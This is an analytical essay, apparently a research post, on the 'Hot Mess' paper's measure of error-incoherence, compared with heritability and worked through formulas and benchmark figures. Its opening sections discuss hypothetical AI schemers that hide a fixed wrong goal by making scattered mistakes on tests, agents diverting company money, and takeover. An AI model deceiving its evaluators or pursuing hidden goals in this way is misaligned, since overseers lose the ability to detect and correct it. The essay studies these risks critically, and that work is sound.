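Hägele and colleagues have accepted part of this argument. The first version of their paper already listed extracting hidden goals as important remaining work, in a discussion of what the results don't show. In the revised summary, they add that their need for well-defined targets limits what they can confidently measure about "open-ended goals or hidden objectives".

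### When it pays to be random

One commenter on RobertM's post pointed out that the best strategy in many games is random. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. A player with a predictable pattern will lose to an opponent who spots it, so the safest strategy is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

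If we score a win as 1 and a loss as −1, a player who follows this strategy will average 0, and no strategy can guarantee a better average. If we take 0 as the target, the squared bias is 0, the variance is 1 and the variance share is 1, the highest possible. If we take winning every round as the target, the squared bias and variance are both 1 and the share is 0.5, even though the player's goal of winning hasn't changed.

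Randomness is useful outside such games too. *Why Be Random?*, a philosophy paper on when random behaviour is rational, gives the example of AlphaZero, a champion Go program that randomizes which moves it explores. The commenter also uses language models for creative writing, where giving the same answer every time would be a serious fault.

This refutes the general claim that a large variance share means a system has no stable aim. It seems less relevant to a science exam, where each question has one right answer and there is no opponent. Johnston had also allowed for this exception, saying that a capable system with a wrong objective would act consistently unless acting randomly was at least as good.

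But Johnston's "at least as good" exception applies to much of what the researchers measured. If an agent wants money in a particular account and can't solve a chemistry question, answering B serves its aim as well as answering C, so its wrong answers can vary from run to run while the aim stays fixed.

### A new goal for every run

An AI can competently pursue a wrong goal in every run and still have a variance share of 1. For example, an AI might control the heating in a building where the right temperature is 20 degrees. At the start of each run it picks a goal of 10 or 30 degrees, with equal probability, and skilfully brings the building to that temperature. The average outcome is 20, so the squared bias is zero. The variance is 100, which makes up all of the error.

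Johnston argued that such a system would be unstable because, unless it remembered which goal it had drawn, it might soon draw another and undo its own work.

This argument depends on how the system remembers. A language model rereads its earlier text as it works, so a goal that it happens to write down near the beginning can guide the rest of the run, even if nothing in its training fixed that goal. Jakub pointed out that language models can act as different characters when prompted appropriately, including some that are more goal-directed. The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues studied usually went separate ways within the first few per cent of a run, which leaves plenty of time to carry out whatever plan they had started on. (Those were different plans for the same job, not different goals.)

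Johnston's argument is stronger for projects that outlast the system's memory of them, as a takeover of the world presumably would. Sohl-Dickstein's point that copies with different aims would have trouble working together also applies here. A system that draws a new goal for each run is therefore probably less dangerous than one with a fixed wrong goal. Still, an agent can do a lot of damage in one run, and it would be misleading to call that damage an industrial accident if the agent was trying to cause it.

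### The same outcomes from different aims

The examples so far fill all four combinations of a low or high variance share with a stable aim or none.

| | Stable aim across runs | No stable aim across runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Low share** | An agent moves a company's money to the same wrong account every time | A broken program prints the same wrong answer every time |
| **High share** | A schemer makes small, scattered mistakes during a test | An agent blunders differently each time, or picks a new wrong goal for each run |

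The variance share depends only on the targets and on how often each outcome occurs on the tested items. Any two systems that produce the same outcomes equally often on those items will have the same share, even if they would behave differently on other items. Collecting a thousand runs instead of 30 gives a more precise share but doesn't help tell the two systems apart, and neither does any other statistic calculated from the same outcomes.

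Behaviour can still be evidence of aims. We work out what people want from what they do, and we can do this because people with different aims usually do different things. If two employees handle a company's money and only one of them wants to steal it, we may find out which from an audit of the accounts, but not from a spelling test. A chemistry exam question is more like the spelling test. The researchers' safety questions are more relevant, since they cover topics such as self-preservation, but a schemer would know which answer its makers wanted. A more useful test would change the circumstances so that different aims lead to different behaviour.

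So the table doesn't rule out that the variance share is sometimes evidence about goals. Its four cells needn't be equally common, and Johnston argues that capable systems with wrong goals will mostly be in the top left. That would hold for the measured share only if the wrong goals affected the systems' behavior on the tested items, and Hägele and colleagues give no evidence that they would.

The same gap affects the finding that the share rises with task length. Another commenter on RobertM's post called this trivially obvious, because models make more mistakes on complex tasks and there is no reason for a wrong goal to have more effect on those tasks. Suppose a wrong goal adds a squared bias of 0.1 to every task, while random mistakes add a variance of 0.1 on short tasks and 0.4 on long ones. The share rises from 0.5 to 0.8, but the goal and its effect stay the same. RobertM agreed that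 the rise with complexity wasn't very surprising, but thought that a rise with model size might be.

The rise may come from the questions rather than the models. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers an alternative explanation for why a model's longer runs on a question are less alike than its shorter ones. For many questions, a long, plausible chain of reasoning may be able to justify more answers than a short one can. Longer runs would then vary more whichever model was answering.

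### Training for reliability

RobertM also argued that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can reliably solve very difficult problems over long periods. If they succeed, they will have built the coherent optimizers that the paper says are hard to build.

Sohl-Dickstein thought this confused the size of the error, which companies are trying to reduce, with its composition, which they aren't trying to change. He expects smarter models to act more like optimizers of what they were trained to achieve, and he is asking what their errors will look like when they fail to achieve it.

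The variance share need not fall as agents become reliable. An agent's squared bias and variance could both fall by a factor of a hundred, which would leave the share unchanged. But training can still change the share. Developers can reduce variance by averaging several answers, which has no effect on bias, and they can reduce bias by correcting a badly chosen objective. They will probably do whichever is easier first, which will change the share even if nobody intends it. The absence of direct pressure on the share therefore gives us no reason to expect it to rise or fall.

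A commenter on the 2023 post made a different argument from training, about goal coherence itself. Companies train AI to be useful, which takes both intelligence and coherence. Less coherent systems would struggle more to take over the world, but also to compete with more coherent ones in the marketplace, and possibly even in training. This is a reason to expect more goal coherence in future systems that measuring today's exam errors would not capture, though it doesn't show how the variance share will change.

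### Harm without coherence

Even if all these objections fail and a high variance share does show that an AI has no stable goal, that may not be reassuring. The writer gwern argued in 2023 that it wouldn't be, in a comment that RobertM considers a sufficient refutation of the original post.

gwern compared people with amoebas. By the standards of the 2023 survey, an amoeba is far more coherent than a person, but people kill amoebas all the time by washing their hands or pouring bleach down the drain. They do it deliberately, by accident and without noticing, and the amoeba's greater coherence is no help to it. The US Congress ranked near the bottom for coherence and still passes laws that everyone else has to live with. What matters in these examples is the difference in power.

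Gwern argued that incoherence would be reassuring only if you could show that it grows fast enough to cancel out the growth in power. Sohl-Dickstein's own post treats an entity's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. By this measure, a system can become much less coherent and still become more effective. For example, if total capability rises from 10 to 100 while the coherent fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.2, effective capability rises from 8 to 20.

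This argument works against the idea that a hot mess would be safe, but the researchers never claimed that. In the first version of their summary, they warned that industrial accidents can cause serious harm. They claimed that the type of risk would be different, and gwern's examples don't settle that because some of them are accidents.

### What the researchers conceded

The researchers' concessions were mainly about language. The one who suggested the narrower label "cross-sample error-consistency" acknowledged that they hadn't studied other kinds of coherence that matter for alignment, such as how few errors a model makes and whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent with each other. The same researcher agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

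Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the summary, which they had written much more hastily than the paper even though more people would read it. The revised version clarifies that the measure is of how much variance contributes to error. It doesn't measure how total error changes with capability, or how similar a model's successful runs are.

| | First wording | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the fraction in the paper | "Incoherence" | "Error-incoherence" |
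| Strength of the results, in the summary | "Evidence" about future failures | "A piece of evidence" about them |
| Effect of scale, in the summary | "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
| Last of four implications, in the summary | Unpredictable AI is still dangerous | The framework has limits, including on hidden objectives |

The new name changes how the abstract reads. Hägele and colleagues first wrote that in several settings larger models "are more incoherent than smaller models", which sounds like a finding about how the models think or what they want. Replacing "incoherent" with "error-incoherent" makes it a finding about what the models' errors consist of. But in the first abstract they also forecast that AIs will be less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. That sentence doesn't use the word "incoherence", and the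 name change does nothing to support its forecast.

*From drift to hot mess failures*, a later post that adopts the narrower label, attributes most of the disagreement to one word having several meanings. That explains some of it, but the case of the schemer would be just as much of a problem if the word were replaced. Hägele and colleagues also keep the old contrast in their revised summary, where they still say that failures become dominated by "incoherence rather than systematic misalignment". Under that wording, a model that repeats a mistake because it never learned some chemistry would count as systematically misaligned.

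RobertM also corrected the post's original claim that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment. After Johnston objected, RobertM called the claim sloppy and changed it to say that coherence increased or stayed the same in most experiments.

Sohl-Dickstein stood by the paper's substance, telling RobertM that the post was wrong about it, that the link between task length and error-incoherence is "extremely robust", and that smarter models doing more complex tasks will therefore make less consistent errors. Johnston still defended the paper at the end of the exchange, but wished much more effort had gone into explaining why its measurements bear on whether powerful AI will be confused or scheming.

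## What the heritability dispute teaches about shares of variance

RobertM and Johnston disagreed about what the variance share reveals about an AI's goals. A third position is that the share correctly measures how much of one model's error comes from differences between runs, but only for a particular set of tasks and particular things varied between runs. On this view, people are wrong to treat the share as a property of the AI. It can change when somebody changes the tasks or what varies, even if the model stays the same.

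Geneticists have argued for decades about heritability, which is also a share of variance. Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, trace the word's modern meaning to a 1937 textbook on animal breeding by J. L. Lush. Before then, it meant "hereditary". Many people still assume that genes fix a highly heritable trait, much as readers of the first Hot Mess abstract could assume that an "incoherent" AI has no goal.

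Nobody seems to have compared heritability with error-incoherence in print. The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight came closest in *So you think you can heritable?*, by asking what percentage of the difference in fiction writing between language models is due to their code rather than their training data or hardware. Dynomight thought an AI expert would find this question odd, because a model needs all three to write anything, and would rather know what happens to the writing if you change the data and keep the code. But that comparison is about differences between models, not between runs of one model, so applying the lessons of heritability to error-incoherence needs a separate argument.

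### Broad and narrow heritability

A genotype is an individual's particular set of genes. Imagine raising a million copies of one person in randomly chosen homes from the population and averaging their adult heights. Geneticists call this average the person's genotypic value for height. Broad heritability, written H², compares how much these averages vary with how much actual heights vary:

H² = variance of genotypic values / variance of the trait

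For the height of adults worldwide, Dynomight gives rough variances of 40 and 50 square centimetres, so H² is about 0.8.

Narrow heritability (h²) counts only additive genetic variance, the part we can predict by adding up a separate effect for each copy of each gene. Each parent passes on one copy of each gene, not the pair, so this part matters most for how closely offspring resemble their parents.

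Lei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability*, explain the difference between H² and h² with a single gene that has two versions, A and a. Suppose the versions are equally common in a field of plants, so a quarter of the plants have AA, half have Aa and a quarter have aa. Plants with at least one A average 104 cm and the rest average 96 cm. The variance of these genotypic values is 12. A straight line that predicts height from the number of A copies accounts for 8 of the 12. It misses the other 4 because one copy of A adds as much height as two. If differences in soil and weather add a variance of 12, the total is 24, so H² is 12/24, or 0.5, and h² is 8/24, or 0.33.

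Nobody can raise a million copies of a person, so researchers often use twins. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary. The usual formula doubles the difference between the two correlations:

heritability = 2 × (correlation of identical twins − correlation of fraternal twins)

If a trait had a correlation of 0.60 between identical twins and 0.35 between fraternal twins, doubling the difference would give a heritability of 0.5. This calculation assumes that identical twins don't have more similar environments than fraternal twins. Moore and Shenk dispute that assumption. For example, identical twins, unlike fraternal twins, often share a placenta.

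### Seeds, legs and eyeglasses

Moore and Shenk retell the best-known warning about heritability, a thought experiment by the geneticist Richard Lewontin. A gardener plants a handful of genetically varied seeds in each of two plots. All the plants get the same light. Those in the first plot all get the same good supply of nutrients, while those in the second get too few.

Suppose that half the seeds in each plot have genes for tall growth. In the good plot the plants reach 110 or 90 cm, and in the poor plot they reach 70 or 50 cm. The variance within each plot is 100. All of it is genetic, because the plants in a plot have identical conditions, so heritability is 1 in both plots. But the plants in the good plot are on average 40 cm taller, entirely because of the nutrients. If we pool the plots, the total variance is 500, of which 100 is genetic, so heritability falls to 0.2 even though the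 plants are the same.

Pooling populations can also raise the share. Dynomight imagines two islands where height varies only by chance within each island, but everyone on one island has a gene that adds 10 cm to their height. Heritability is 0 on each island and 0.5 for the two together.

North and South Korea resemble the two plots. Researchers have often measured the heritability of height at close to 0.9, in many populations. Moore and Shenk report that South Koreans are almost five inches taller on average than North Koreans, although the two gene pools hardly differ, and they point to food supply as the reason.

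A trait can also depend heavily on genes yet have a heritability near zero. Heritability concerns the differences between people, and genes that everyone shares don't produce any. Genes build our legs, for example, but almost everyone has two, and most people with fewer have lost one through accident or illness. Suppose that in a town of 100,000 people, 100 have lost a leg in accidents and one was born without a leg because of a rare gene. Genetic differences then account for only about one per cent of the variance in the number of legs. Steven Byrnes makes the same point about arms in *Heritability: Five Battles*.

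High heritability doesn't make a trait hard to change, either. The economist Arthur Goldberger pointed out that glasses would correct bad eyesight even if every difference in eyesight were genetic. Lewontin made the same argument about inborn errors of metabolism, a group of inherited disorders. He wrote that if a heritability of 1 ruled out treatment, these disorders would be incurable forever, and they aren't.

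### Why analysing variance is not analysing causes

Lewontin was arguing against the psychologist Arthur Jensen, who in 1969 had put the heritability of IQ scores at about 0.8 and concluded that the gap in average scores between black and white Americans must reflect genetic differences. The two plots show that this doesn't follow, since genes can account for a high share of the variance within each group even when the gap between the groups is entirely environmental.

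Lewontin made a more general argument in a 1974 article, reprinted as *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006). If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Genes and environment are like the mortar and the bricks, so we can't sensibly assign a number of inches of a man's height to each.

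Geneticists therefore divide up differences from the average instead:

Y − μ = (G − μ) + (E − μ) + GE + e

Here Y is one plant's height and μ is the average of the whole population. G is the average for plants with the same genotype, and E is the average for plants in the same environment. GE is whatever remains for that combination of genotype and environment after adding the two separate effects, and e is everything else, so the equation always balances. But G is an average over the environments in the population, and E is an average over its genotypes. Lewontin called this a "local analysis" because its results apply only to one population at one time.

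He thought that geneticists should study the norm of reaction, which is the curve of outcomes that a genotype gives across environments. Suppose that two equally common genotypes of a plant grow as follows:

| | 10 °C | 20 °C | 30 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 20 cm | 22 cm | 24 cm |
| Genotype 2 | 12 cm | 22 cm | 32 cm |

If every plant grows at 10 °C, all the variance is genetic and heritability is 1. If three-quarters of the plants grow at 10 °C and the rest at 20 °C, heritability is 0.48. If the plants are spread evenly over the three temperatures, both genotypes average 22 cm and heritability is 0. Each genotype responds to temperature in the same way in all three cases, so heritability changes only because the mix of temperatures does.

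Genetic differences can affect how much the plants vary even when heritability is 0. In the evenly spread population the variance is about 35. If a farmer there removes all the genetic variation by sowing only genotype 2, the variance nearly doubles, to about 67, because genotype 2 is more sensitive to temperature. Lewontin used a similar case to show that the genetic part of the variance isn't the amount that would disappear if everyone had the same genes.

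He allowed one exception, for parallel curves, where the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment and an analysis of variance can recover it. Even then, the share of variance can change. The plants in the two plots had parallel curves, with a constant 20 cm between tall and short genotypes, and heritability still fell from 1 to 0.2 when we pooled the plots.

Real curves often cross, as many did when Lewontin plotted how well fruit-fly larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. Macmillan's *The norm of reaction concept* shows a classic experiment in which botanists took three cuttings from each of seven plants and grew one at each of three elevations. The plant whose cuttings grew tallest at the lowest and highest elevations had one of the shortest at the middle elevation.

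Northcott also holds that analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring how strong a cause is. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's examples confuse the statistical effect of a location with its measurable properties, such as temperature. This warning applies to AI research too, where "the effect of task length" may really be the effect of whatever makes some tasks long.

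### What the share predicts

Heritability has survived these attacks partly because breeders can use it. The breeder's equation is

R = h² × S

S, the selection differential, is how far the chosen parents' average exceeds the population average. R, the response, is how far the next generation's average moves. Suppose the cows in a herd average 30 litres of milk a day, and a farmer breeds only from animals that average 36, counting each bull at the yield of his female relatives. S is then 6 litres. If h² is 0.3, R is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 litres, so the next generation should average 31.8 litres. The farmer can predict this without knowing which genes are involved or how they work.

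Lewontin accepted predictions of this kind as a legitimate use of the analysis, as long as it separates out the additive part. He objected that these predictions don't help anyone decide how to treat a disease or improve a school.

Defenders can fairly reply that the share is informative about familiar interventions. Dynomight treats heritability as a guide to how much hope there is of changing a trait through genes or environments that are already common. If eye color has a heritability near 1, reading to children or moving them to the mountains won't change it, because families already differ in these ways and their children's eyes don't differ as a result. An unusual intervention might still work. Byrnes adds that heritability's usefulness depends on the purpose. It is useful for guessing an adopted child's risk of alcoholism from the biological parents, but much less useful for finding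 out how alcoholism develops.

Error-incoherence supports a similar prediction. Averaging removes only the variance, so for squared error and a very large number of independent runs,

error removed by averaging = error-incoherence × total error

The five answers near 100 had an error of 72 and an error-incoherence of 0.11, so averaging many such runs would remove about 8 of the 72. Like the breeder's equation, this calculation needs a second number besides the share, in this case the total error. It also applies only to the same model on the same tasks. A breeder who used the herd's h² to predict the yield of different animals in another climate would be guessing, and using this share to forecast how future AIs will do on longer tasks has a similar problem.

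### Large variances with small shares

The breeder's equation made heritability the standard measure of how readily a population can evolve. Hansen, Pélabon and Houle (2011), in *Heritability is not Evolvability*, found that it is a very poor measure. They searched every issue of two journals from 1992 to 2009 and collected 1,465 estimates from 157 studies. For each estimate, they compared heritability with another measure, additive variance divided by the square of the trait's average. Heritability accounted for about 1.3 per cent of the variation in the other measure.

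To see how the measures can disagree, take two traits that both average 10 units:

| | Additive variance | Total variance | Heritability | Additive variance / average² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait A | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Trait B | 4 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

Trait A is more heritable, but trait B has four times as much additive variance for selection to act on. Suppose selection is strong enough that a 1 per cent increase in either trait raises fitness (roughly, the number of surviving offspring) by 1 per cent. Trait A then grows by 1 per cent in a generation and trait B by 4 per cent.

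The breeder's equation still holds for both traits. Let V_A be the additive variance, V_P the total variance and β the strength of selection, meaning the change in fitness for each unit of the trait. Then h² is V_A/V_P, and S is β × V_P, so

R = (V_A / V_P) × (β × V_P) = V_A × β

Extra variation from the environment lowers heritability and raises the selection differential by the same factor, so the total variance cancels out. Heritability alone therefore isn't enough to predict how fast the trait will change.

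Hansen and colleagues compare heritability to a rubber scale that stretches when we measure something large. Life-history traits such as fertility tend to have low heritabilities even though they tend to have a lot of genetic variation, because their other sources of variation are larger still.

Dividing by the squared average makes sense only for traits with a true zero, such as length or weight. Biologists still disagree about which measure to use. In *On The Importance Of Scale In Evolutionary Quantitative Genetics*, Hansen, Holstad and colleagues (2024) argued against a 2023 textbook's preference for heritability.

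Error-incoherence, like heritability, is a share of a total that can vary, and Hägele and colleagues use it to compare models of different ability. Models with equal shares can have very different amounts of scatter, and a model with more scatter can have the smaller share.

### Two recent disputes about the denominator

Geneticists know this and still argue about which heritability is right. In the debate over "missing heritability", twin studies have put the heritability of many human traits at 0.6 or higher, while estimates from DNA are almost always much lower. In *Missing Heritability Revisited*, Turkheimer takes about 0.3 as the average across traits from the latest comparisons within families. He accepts that genes affect how people differ in every trait, but he objects to the idea that there is one true heritability to find. Heritability is a ratio of two variances, and both depend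 on the time and place.

Some of the gap comes from faulty assumptions and limited data. Geneticist Sasha Gusev notes, in a reply included in *Highlights From The Comments On Missing Heritability*, that twin models count some interactions between genes and the family environment as heritability. But some of the gap would remain with perfect data, because the methods measure different things. Lei and colleagues show this with made-up traits whose causes they know exactly. One depends on a child's own genes, the parents' genes and chance. Its heritability is 0.64 by the usual definition for a whole population and 0.29 by the twin formula.

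Both numbers are correct. Across a population, children with a certain gene tend to have parents with the same gene, so the first calculation counts some of the parents' influence as an effect of the child's genes. The twin formula compares children who have the same parents, so its genetic share excludes that influence.

Lei and colleagues then add their own definition. They compare each person with an imaginary non-identical twin who lives through exactly the same environment, and divide the variance of the difference between the two by twice the variance of the trait. For the same made-up trait, this gives 0.14. They argue that this definition makes the causal question explicit, but warn that any heritability is "just one number".

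A dispute about the heritability of lifespan is an even clearer case. Twin studies had usually put it at 0.20 to 0.25. Shenhar, Pridham and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability of intrinsic human life span is about 50%*, argued that deaths from outside causes, such as accidents and infections, had hidden the influence of genes. They divided each person's risk of dying into a constant outside part and an internal part that rises with age and depends on genes, and fitted this model to records of Danish and Swedish twins. When they simulated the twins' lives with the outside part set to zero, heritability rose to about 0.55.

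The reason is visible in their formula for the correlation between identical twins. They imagine the population as groups of people with the same genes:

correlation = variance between group averages / (variance between group averages + average variance within groups)

Deaths from outside causes, such as a fatal accident at 25, have nothing to do with how slowly somebody would have aged. They pull the group averages closer together and spread out the lifespans within each group, so the fraction of variance between groups falls. In a simulation with three groups, adding outside deaths at a historical rate cut the correlation from 0.37 to 0.13. Data on Swedish twins born between 1900 and 1935 show a similar pattern. Between the earliest and latest births, the risk of outside death fell to about a third of its initial level, and the uncorrected heritability estimate roughly doubled.

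Critics mostly objected to what the new number was supposed to mean. Dynomight, in *Heritability of human life span is about 50% when heritability is redefined*, pointed out that the number describes a simulated world in which nobody dies of anything unrelated to ageing. Dynomight read the paper's own curves as giving about 0.4 at today's level of outside risk. The demographer Tim Riffe, in Science Media Centre Spain's *Human life expectancy is more hereditary than previously thought* (2026), called the new figure a model-based estimate tied to one definition of "intrinsic" lifespan. He added that the study treats outside mortality as a constant background risk, whereas demographers usually take the term to mean deaths from external or behavioural causes, which vary greatly with age and social conditions.

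*Omitted familial extrinsic risk inflates inferred intrinsic lifespan heritability* (2026) adds a technical objection. If vulnerability to outside causes of death runs in families, the model wrongly counts some of that vulnerability as slow or fast ageing. In simulations, this error raised the heritability estimate by about nine percentage points.

Shenhar and colleagues would agree with much of this, since they write that heritability is not a fixed quantity like the gravitational constant. The estimate rose from 0.23 to 0.55 because they removed a source of variation from the denominator, not because the twins' genes changed. Whether they should have removed it depends on the question. Somebody searching for genes that affect ageing may want the higher number, but somebody who wants to know how similar the lifespans of actual twins were needs the lower one.

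### From heritability to AI error

Most of these lessons have a counterpart in AI error.

| Heritability | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|
| It describes one population in its actual environments. | It describes one model on one set of tasks, with certain things varying between runs. |
| Two plots can each have a share of 1, while nutrients cause the whole difference between them. | Two models can have the same share, while a difference in training makes one err ten times as often. |
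| Genes build legs but explain almost none of the variation in their number. | An aim can guide everything an AI does and add nothing to its error, if pursuing the aim produces right answers. |
| Glasses correct an inherited defect. | A clearer instruction may correct an error that an AI makes in every run. |
| Plants that do equally well at one temperature can differ greatly at another. | AIs that make the same errors on a test can behave differently when circumstances change. |
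| Removing accidental deaths raises the heritability of lifespan. | Using the same prompt for every run can lower the share, although the model is the same. |
| A trait can have a large additive variance and a low heritability. | A model can have a lot of scatter and a low share, if its squared bias is larger still. |

However, one important way the analogy fails is that anybody with access to an AI can run it again. Lewontin thought it impossible to measure norms of reaction for complex human traits, because nobody can test the same genotype in a variety of environments. Lei and colleagues can only calculate upper and lower limits for their version of heritability, because nobody can observe one person with two sets of genes. AI researchers can give one model the same task a thousand times, then change one detail and run it a thousand more. They can therefore measure an AI's norm of reaction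 directly, at least for the circumstances they can reproduce. This means they mostly lack the good excuse that human geneticists had for relying on shares of variance.

Squared bias also measures distance from a target, whereas heritability uses only variances, so a cause that affects everyone equally doesn't show up in it. Moore and Shenk imagine a neighbourhood where every house has flammable walls but only those with space heaters burn down. The heaters account for all the variation in fires, so a study of variation would miss the role of the walls. Error-incoherence is better in this respect, because a cause that pushes every run equally far from the target still adds to squared bias.

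Squared error is also easier to divide into shares than variation in a trait. Mean squared error is exactly the sum of variance and squared bias. Genetic and environmental effects can interact and can be correlated, so geneticists have to decide where to count the overlap.

Bias and variance are not separate causes of error. Suppose an agent always aims to move money to the wrong account and does so whenever the account is unguarded, which happens by chance in three runs out of ten. If we score a theft as 1 and no theft as 0, with 0 as the target, the average outcome is 0.3. The squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, so variance makes up 70% of the error even though all of the error comes from one stable aim.

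## What the variance share of error measures

The thieving agent stole nothing in 70% of runs, and its variance share is also 70%. The two figures match because, when each run either passes or fails, the variance share on a single item always equals the pass rate.

Let p be the probability that a run passes. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, with 1 as the target. A failed run has a squared error of 1 and a passed run has none, so the average error is 1 − p. The average outcome is p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)². Variance is the rest of the error:

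variance = (1 − p) − (1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

share = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a single pass-or-fail item, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. An agent that passes a unit test in 97 runs out of 100 has an error-incoherence of 0.97, whether the three failures come from three different bugs or from the same one.

The squared bias, (1 − p)², is the probability that two separate runs both fail, whether or not they fail in the same way. An agent that breaks a program differently in each of 30 runs, but fails the same unit test every time, has a variance share of 0 on that test. Its errors are perfectly coherent by this measure, though most people would call the agent a hot mess.

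### Rerunning a failure

For a set of items, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances and the errors before dividing:

pooled share = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

Suppose an agent takes two tests 100 times each, and passes one 90% of the time and the other 10%. It fails 10 times on the easier test and 90 times on the harder one. If we rerun all 100 failures, we expect 9 passes from the easier test and 9 from the harder one, or 18% of the reruns. The formula gives the same share, (0.09 + 0.09)/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.18.

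For any set of tests, the pooled variance share is the chance that a rerun of a randomly drawn failure passes. This is because a test with pass probability p contributes failures in proportion to 1 − p, and a rerun of any of those failures passes with probability p.

We can calculate the variance share from any evaluation that repeats its tasks. *ComponentBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computer interfaces, includes 278 tasks that each agent attempted twice. GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% on average, and its result changed between runs on 17.3% of the tasks. It failed 264 times over the two runs, including 48 times on tasks that it passed in the other run, so its share is 0.18. Gemini 3 Flash passed 95.1% on average, and its result changed on only 2.5% of the tasks. It failed 27 times, including 7 times on tasks that it passed in the other run, so its share is 0.26.

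Gemini is therefore the more "incoherent" agent, although its result changed on only 7 tasks, compared with 48 for GPT-5 mini. This is weak evidence about which model is better, because the agents controlled the computer in different ways and 27 failures is a small sample.

Many evaluations of coding agents already report the two numbers that this calculation needs. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, and pass@2 is the chance that at least one of two attempts does. The difference between them is the chance that an agent fails and then succeeds, so

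pooled share = (pass@2 − pass@1) / (1 − pass@1)

For example, if pass@1 is 0.80 and pass@2 is 0.86, the share is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 38 models five times on each task and estimated pass@2 from every pair of the five runs. The same method would give the share for much newer models than those Hägele and colleagues tested.

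### The formula for programming tasks

Hägele and colleagues' formula for SWE-bench Verified has the same form except for the weighting. They calculate each unit test's squared bias and variance from its mean result over 30 runs, average these over all the unit tests in a task, and then add up the averages across tasks. A unit test in a task with 100 tests therefore counts for a hundredth as much as the only test in another task.

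Averaging within tasks first can change the share a good deal. Suppose one task has a single unit test that the agent passes 90% of the time, and another has 100 unit tests, each of which it passes 10% of the time. If every unit test counted equally, the share would be about 0.10, because nearly all the failures would come from the second task. Averaging within tasks first gives 0.18. This is the chance that another run passes a unit test that one run failed, if we find the failure by picking a task at random, then one of its unit tests and one of the runs, and keeping the result only if it is a failure.

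A variance share of 0.9 doesn't mean that a second attempt would complete nine out of ten failed tasks, because a rerun might pass the unit test that failed before and fail a different one.

The variance share also depends on how unfinished runs are scored. When an agent reaches the limit on time or messages, Hägele and colleagues score the task as if the code hadn't changed, so all the unit tests for the repair fail. If an agent is too slow to finish on any run, all of its error on that task is squared bias, just as it would be if the agent consistently pursued a wrong goal.

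The formula also slightly underestimates the variance share because it compares each failure with all 30 runs, including the failed run itself. On average, this multiplies the variance by 29/30, which makes the measured share about 3% too low in relative terms. This hardly matters with 30 runs but would matter with three.

### Several ways to be wrong

A multiple-choice question records which wrong answer a model gave, so it can distinguish a repeated mistake from a scattered one. Write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option, and measure its squared distance from the list for the correct answer. This is the Brier score, one of the scoring rules that Hägele and colleagues used. (Their main results use a logarithmic rule, but they report similar patterns for both.)

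A right answer has a distance of 0. A wrong answer differs from the correct list in two places, so its squared distance is 2 and the average error is 2(1 − p). Let S be the sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong options. The average answer is a list of the probabilities of all the options, and its squared distance from the correct list is

squared bias = (1 − p)² + S

Subtracting this from the error leaves

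variance = 1 − p² − S

share = (1 − p² − S) / (2(1 − p))

If every failure is the same, S is (1 − p)² and the share is p, as it is for a pass-or-fail test. If the failures all differ, S approaches 0 and the share approaches (1 + p)/2. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the share is 0.90 if it always makes the same mistake and only slightly higher, about 0.95, if its mistakes all differ.

A question with four options leaves even less room for the difference:

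| Behaviour on one question | Right | Wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually right, always the same mistake | 90% | 10% on one option | 0.90 |
| Usually right, scattered mistakes | 90% | 3.3% on each of three options | 0.93 |
| Guesses evenly among all the options | 25% | 25% on each of three options | 0.50 |
| Never right, scattered mistakes | 0% | 33.3% on each of three options | 0.33 |
| Never right, always the same mistake | 0% | 100% on one option | 0 |

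The model that is never right and picks evenly among the wrong options has no pattern to its mistakes, and its share is 0.33. The model with one recurring mistake has a share of 0.90 because it usually gets the question right. At a 90% pass rate, changing from identical to scattered mistakes adds 0.03 to the share. Raising the pass rate from 0% to 90%, with scattered mistakes in both cases, adds 0.60.

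The variance share is also the average score we would get if we picked failures at random and ran their questions again. A rerun scores 1 if it is right, ½ if it is wrong in a different way and 0 if it repeats the same wrong answer. A correct rerun counts twice as much as a new mistake, and is also far more common on questions that the model usually gets right.

This makes it hard to name the measure well. In reply to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers proposed "cross-sample error-consistency", but even that suggests a comparison between one error and another. At least for capable models, the share mostly measures whether an error happens again at all.

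These formulas assume that the model names one option in each run. They don't apply to the results where Hägele and colleagues asked models to give a probability for every option.

### How pass rates are spread over items

On a single item, a high pass rate means a high variance share. This doesn't hold across a whole test, because a model can have a high average pass rate and still fail some items every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) contrasts an agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of its tasks with one that has a 60% chance of success on every task, and argues that the predictable agent is far more manageable. The predictable agent has a pooled share of 0, and the other has a share of 0.6.

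The variance share can range more widely for stronger models. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 passed 96.6% of its runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Its variance share for whole tasks would be 0 if all its failures came from 17 tasks it never solved, and 0.966 if it had the same 3.4% chance of failing every task.

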